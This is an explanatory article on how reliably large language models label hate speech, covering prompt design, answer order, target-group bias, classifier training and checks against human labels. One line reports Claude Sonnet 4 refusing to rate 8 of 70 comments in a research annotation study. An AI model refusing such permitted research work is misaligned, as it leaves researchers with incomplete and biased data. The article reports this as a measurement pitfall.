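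On a reference set of 70 comments, the models' answers about hate agreed with each other more (alpha of 0.86) than people's did (0.66). But of the ten questions, the hate question had the lowest agreement between the models and the median human answer, with an average kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.90 for sentiment. Matching labels from several models are therefore no better evidence of where hate speech begins than repeated labels from one model.

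Sachdeva and Boudol think the models tend to call a comment hate speech when negative language appears near the name of a group, perhaps because of safety training. They did not test this, but it could explain why GPT-5.4 labelled fewer Davidson tweets as hate speech than people did, yet flagged Measuring Hate Speech comments more readily than people did. Much of the Davidson corpus is everyday swearing, while most Measuring Hate Speech comments refer to an identity group. The studies also define hate differently, which may be part of the reason.

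*MCML*, a machine learning centre in Munich, lists a 2026 paper on the same corpus in which models' ratings correlated positively with human ratings on insult, humiliation and attack, but negatively on respect, sentiment and hate speech. This conflicts with the high agreement that Sachdeva and Boudol found. The cause may be the order of the answers. In the questionnaire that Sachdeva and Boudol reproduce, the most hateful answer comes first for the three questions with reversed results and last for the other three, so a mistake in numbering the answers would produce this pattern.

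#### Capability, order and target group

More capable models tended to flag less. Across 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability, which accounts for about 27% of the variation in severity. The more capable models also tend to be newer and to reason before answering, so capability itself may not be the cause.

Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed most of the questions, putting genocide first and sentiment near the end. The four least capable of the nine models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5) became significantly less likely to flag content. GPT-OSS changed most. In cases where it had been equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, it would now choose the more hateful one only about 35% of the time. The overall hate question stayed last in both versions, so the test doesn't show what happens if a prompt starts with it.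 The reversed prompt also dropped an example of dehumanisation, which may have affected the answers to that question.

The thresholds varied with the group that a comment was about:

- All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general thresholds predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people.
- They were generally less ready to flag comments about gay people.
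- For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less ready to flag and the less capable ones readier.

These differences are measured against human ratings, which have their own biases. A model that flags more hate against Muslims may be flagging too much, or detecting hostility that a mostly White and often Christian group of annotators missed.

### Negative words about immigration

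The TikTok study provides more direct evidence that models can mistake negative language near a mention of a group for hate. It looked for hostility to immigrants in comments on the accounts of six German parties. The main prompt asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, for instance through hostility or stereotypes. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

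GPT-5.2 flagged 21.8% of 25,974 comments when asked these two questions and 30.2% when asked a single question about hostility. The drop was especially large for comments about welfare and economic competition, from 62% to 34%, which is almost the same as the human share. The researchers conclude that the single question had let the model rely on immigration words appearing alongside negative language. The two questions did not always prevent this, and the model still flagged comments about border control 49 percentage points more often than people did.

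The overall rate of 21.8% is also probably further from human judgment than it looks. Crowdworkers found hostility in 21.7% of the test comments, but the researchers had oversampled comments flagged by the single-question prompt. The crowdworkers confirmed only 49% of those flags. Adjusting for this oversampling gives a human rate of roughly 17% for the whole pool.

GPT-5.2's labels were still good enough to train useful classifiers. The team tested four types of classifier against human majority labels. With 3,800 training labels, GPT-5.2 and human labels worked about equally well. With 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four types reached an F1 of 0.62 to 0.66 on hostile comments, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 with 3,800 human labels, while the fourth did worse. The larger GPT-5.2 set cost about a tenth as much to label as the human set.

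The classifiers trained on the GPT-5.2 labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% for the classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only uncertain comments to reviewers would miss more of these errors. Because the task has no offensive class, the study doesn't show whether two questions would help a model separate hate from ordinary insults.

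### Who is speaking, and how

A label can depend on who wrote the post. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (2025), Thomas Davidson, who led the 2017 study, gave models and 1,854 people a hate speech policy and simulated posts that varied in their slurs and in the author's identity. The larger models' judgments were close to people's, but biases linked to demographics and particular words remained, especially in smaller models. An earlier audit of GPT-4o, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that the model's judgments of racist language and reclaimed slurs varied with the author's race, much as people's did.

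This ability helps little when a dataset contains only the text of the tweets, because the prompter would have to guess who wrote each one.

Models also differ in how they treat slurs. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven moderation systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated slurs as harmful even in sentences praising the group, while the other systems seemed to judge by the overall sentiment. Both approaches can mislabel text. A rule based on slurs would flag reclaimed uses, and a rule based on sentiment would accept sarcasm such as "How lovely, another foreign family on our street".

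The length of a model's reasoning may help identify difficult posts. In *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025), Davidson used nearly 30,000 pairs of posts to ask people and three reasoning models which post was more likely to break a policy. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 4.5 seconds longer and the models produced much longer reasoning. Davidson suggests sending cases with long reasoning to a human. Reasoning length could supplement stated confidence, although a comparison being hard doesn't mean the model's answer is wrong.

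Most of the models in these studies are out of date. As of December 2026, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 are one generation old, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama 3 models are older. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to the prompt than GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may well be less sensitive too, but the share of texts they label as hate speech could rise or fall.

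### Checks before trusting the labels

The most important check is to have people label a random sample of the same posts under the same definition, without seeing the model's answers. The team should then count how many offensive posts the model labelled hate and how many hate posts it labelled offensive, because overall agreement can hide both mistakes.

The sample also makes it possible to correct an estimate of how common hate is. If the model flags a share *m* of all posts, a share *r* of the real hate and a share *f* of everything else, the corrected share of hate is

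(*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose the model flags 30% of all posts, and the human labels show that it catches 80% of the hate and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. The corrected share of hate is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or 23%. If the 15% was measured on 300 non-hateful posts, its margin of error is about four percentage points, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 18% to 28% even if the other two figures are exact. The false-alarm rate *f* matters even more when hate is rare, as Tonneau and colleagues saw from GPT-5.1's false alarms on random tweets.

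Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs, using the model that will do the real labelling. This is cheap, since labelling 3,000 tweets three times with GPT-5.4 cost them about $12 one at a time and $3 in batches. If the share of tweets labelled as hate speech differs noticeably between designs, the team should report the range and read the tweets whose labels changed.

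The team should also write a few dozen test posts about different groups, including reclaimed slurs, quoted abuse, polite calls for exclusion and harsh criticism of a policy. It should check which way the answers are numbered and whether any are missing. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to rate 8 of the 70 reference comments in the Sachdeva and Boudol study. If the model mostly refuses to rate the worst posts, leaving those posts out will make hate look rarer than it is.

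In a study of sentiment, hate will look more negative than it is if the model labels negative posts about a group as hate even when they don't attack anyone. Using separate prompts for sentiment and hate avoids one source of this error, but checking whether the hate labels depend too heavily on tone requires comparing them with human labels.
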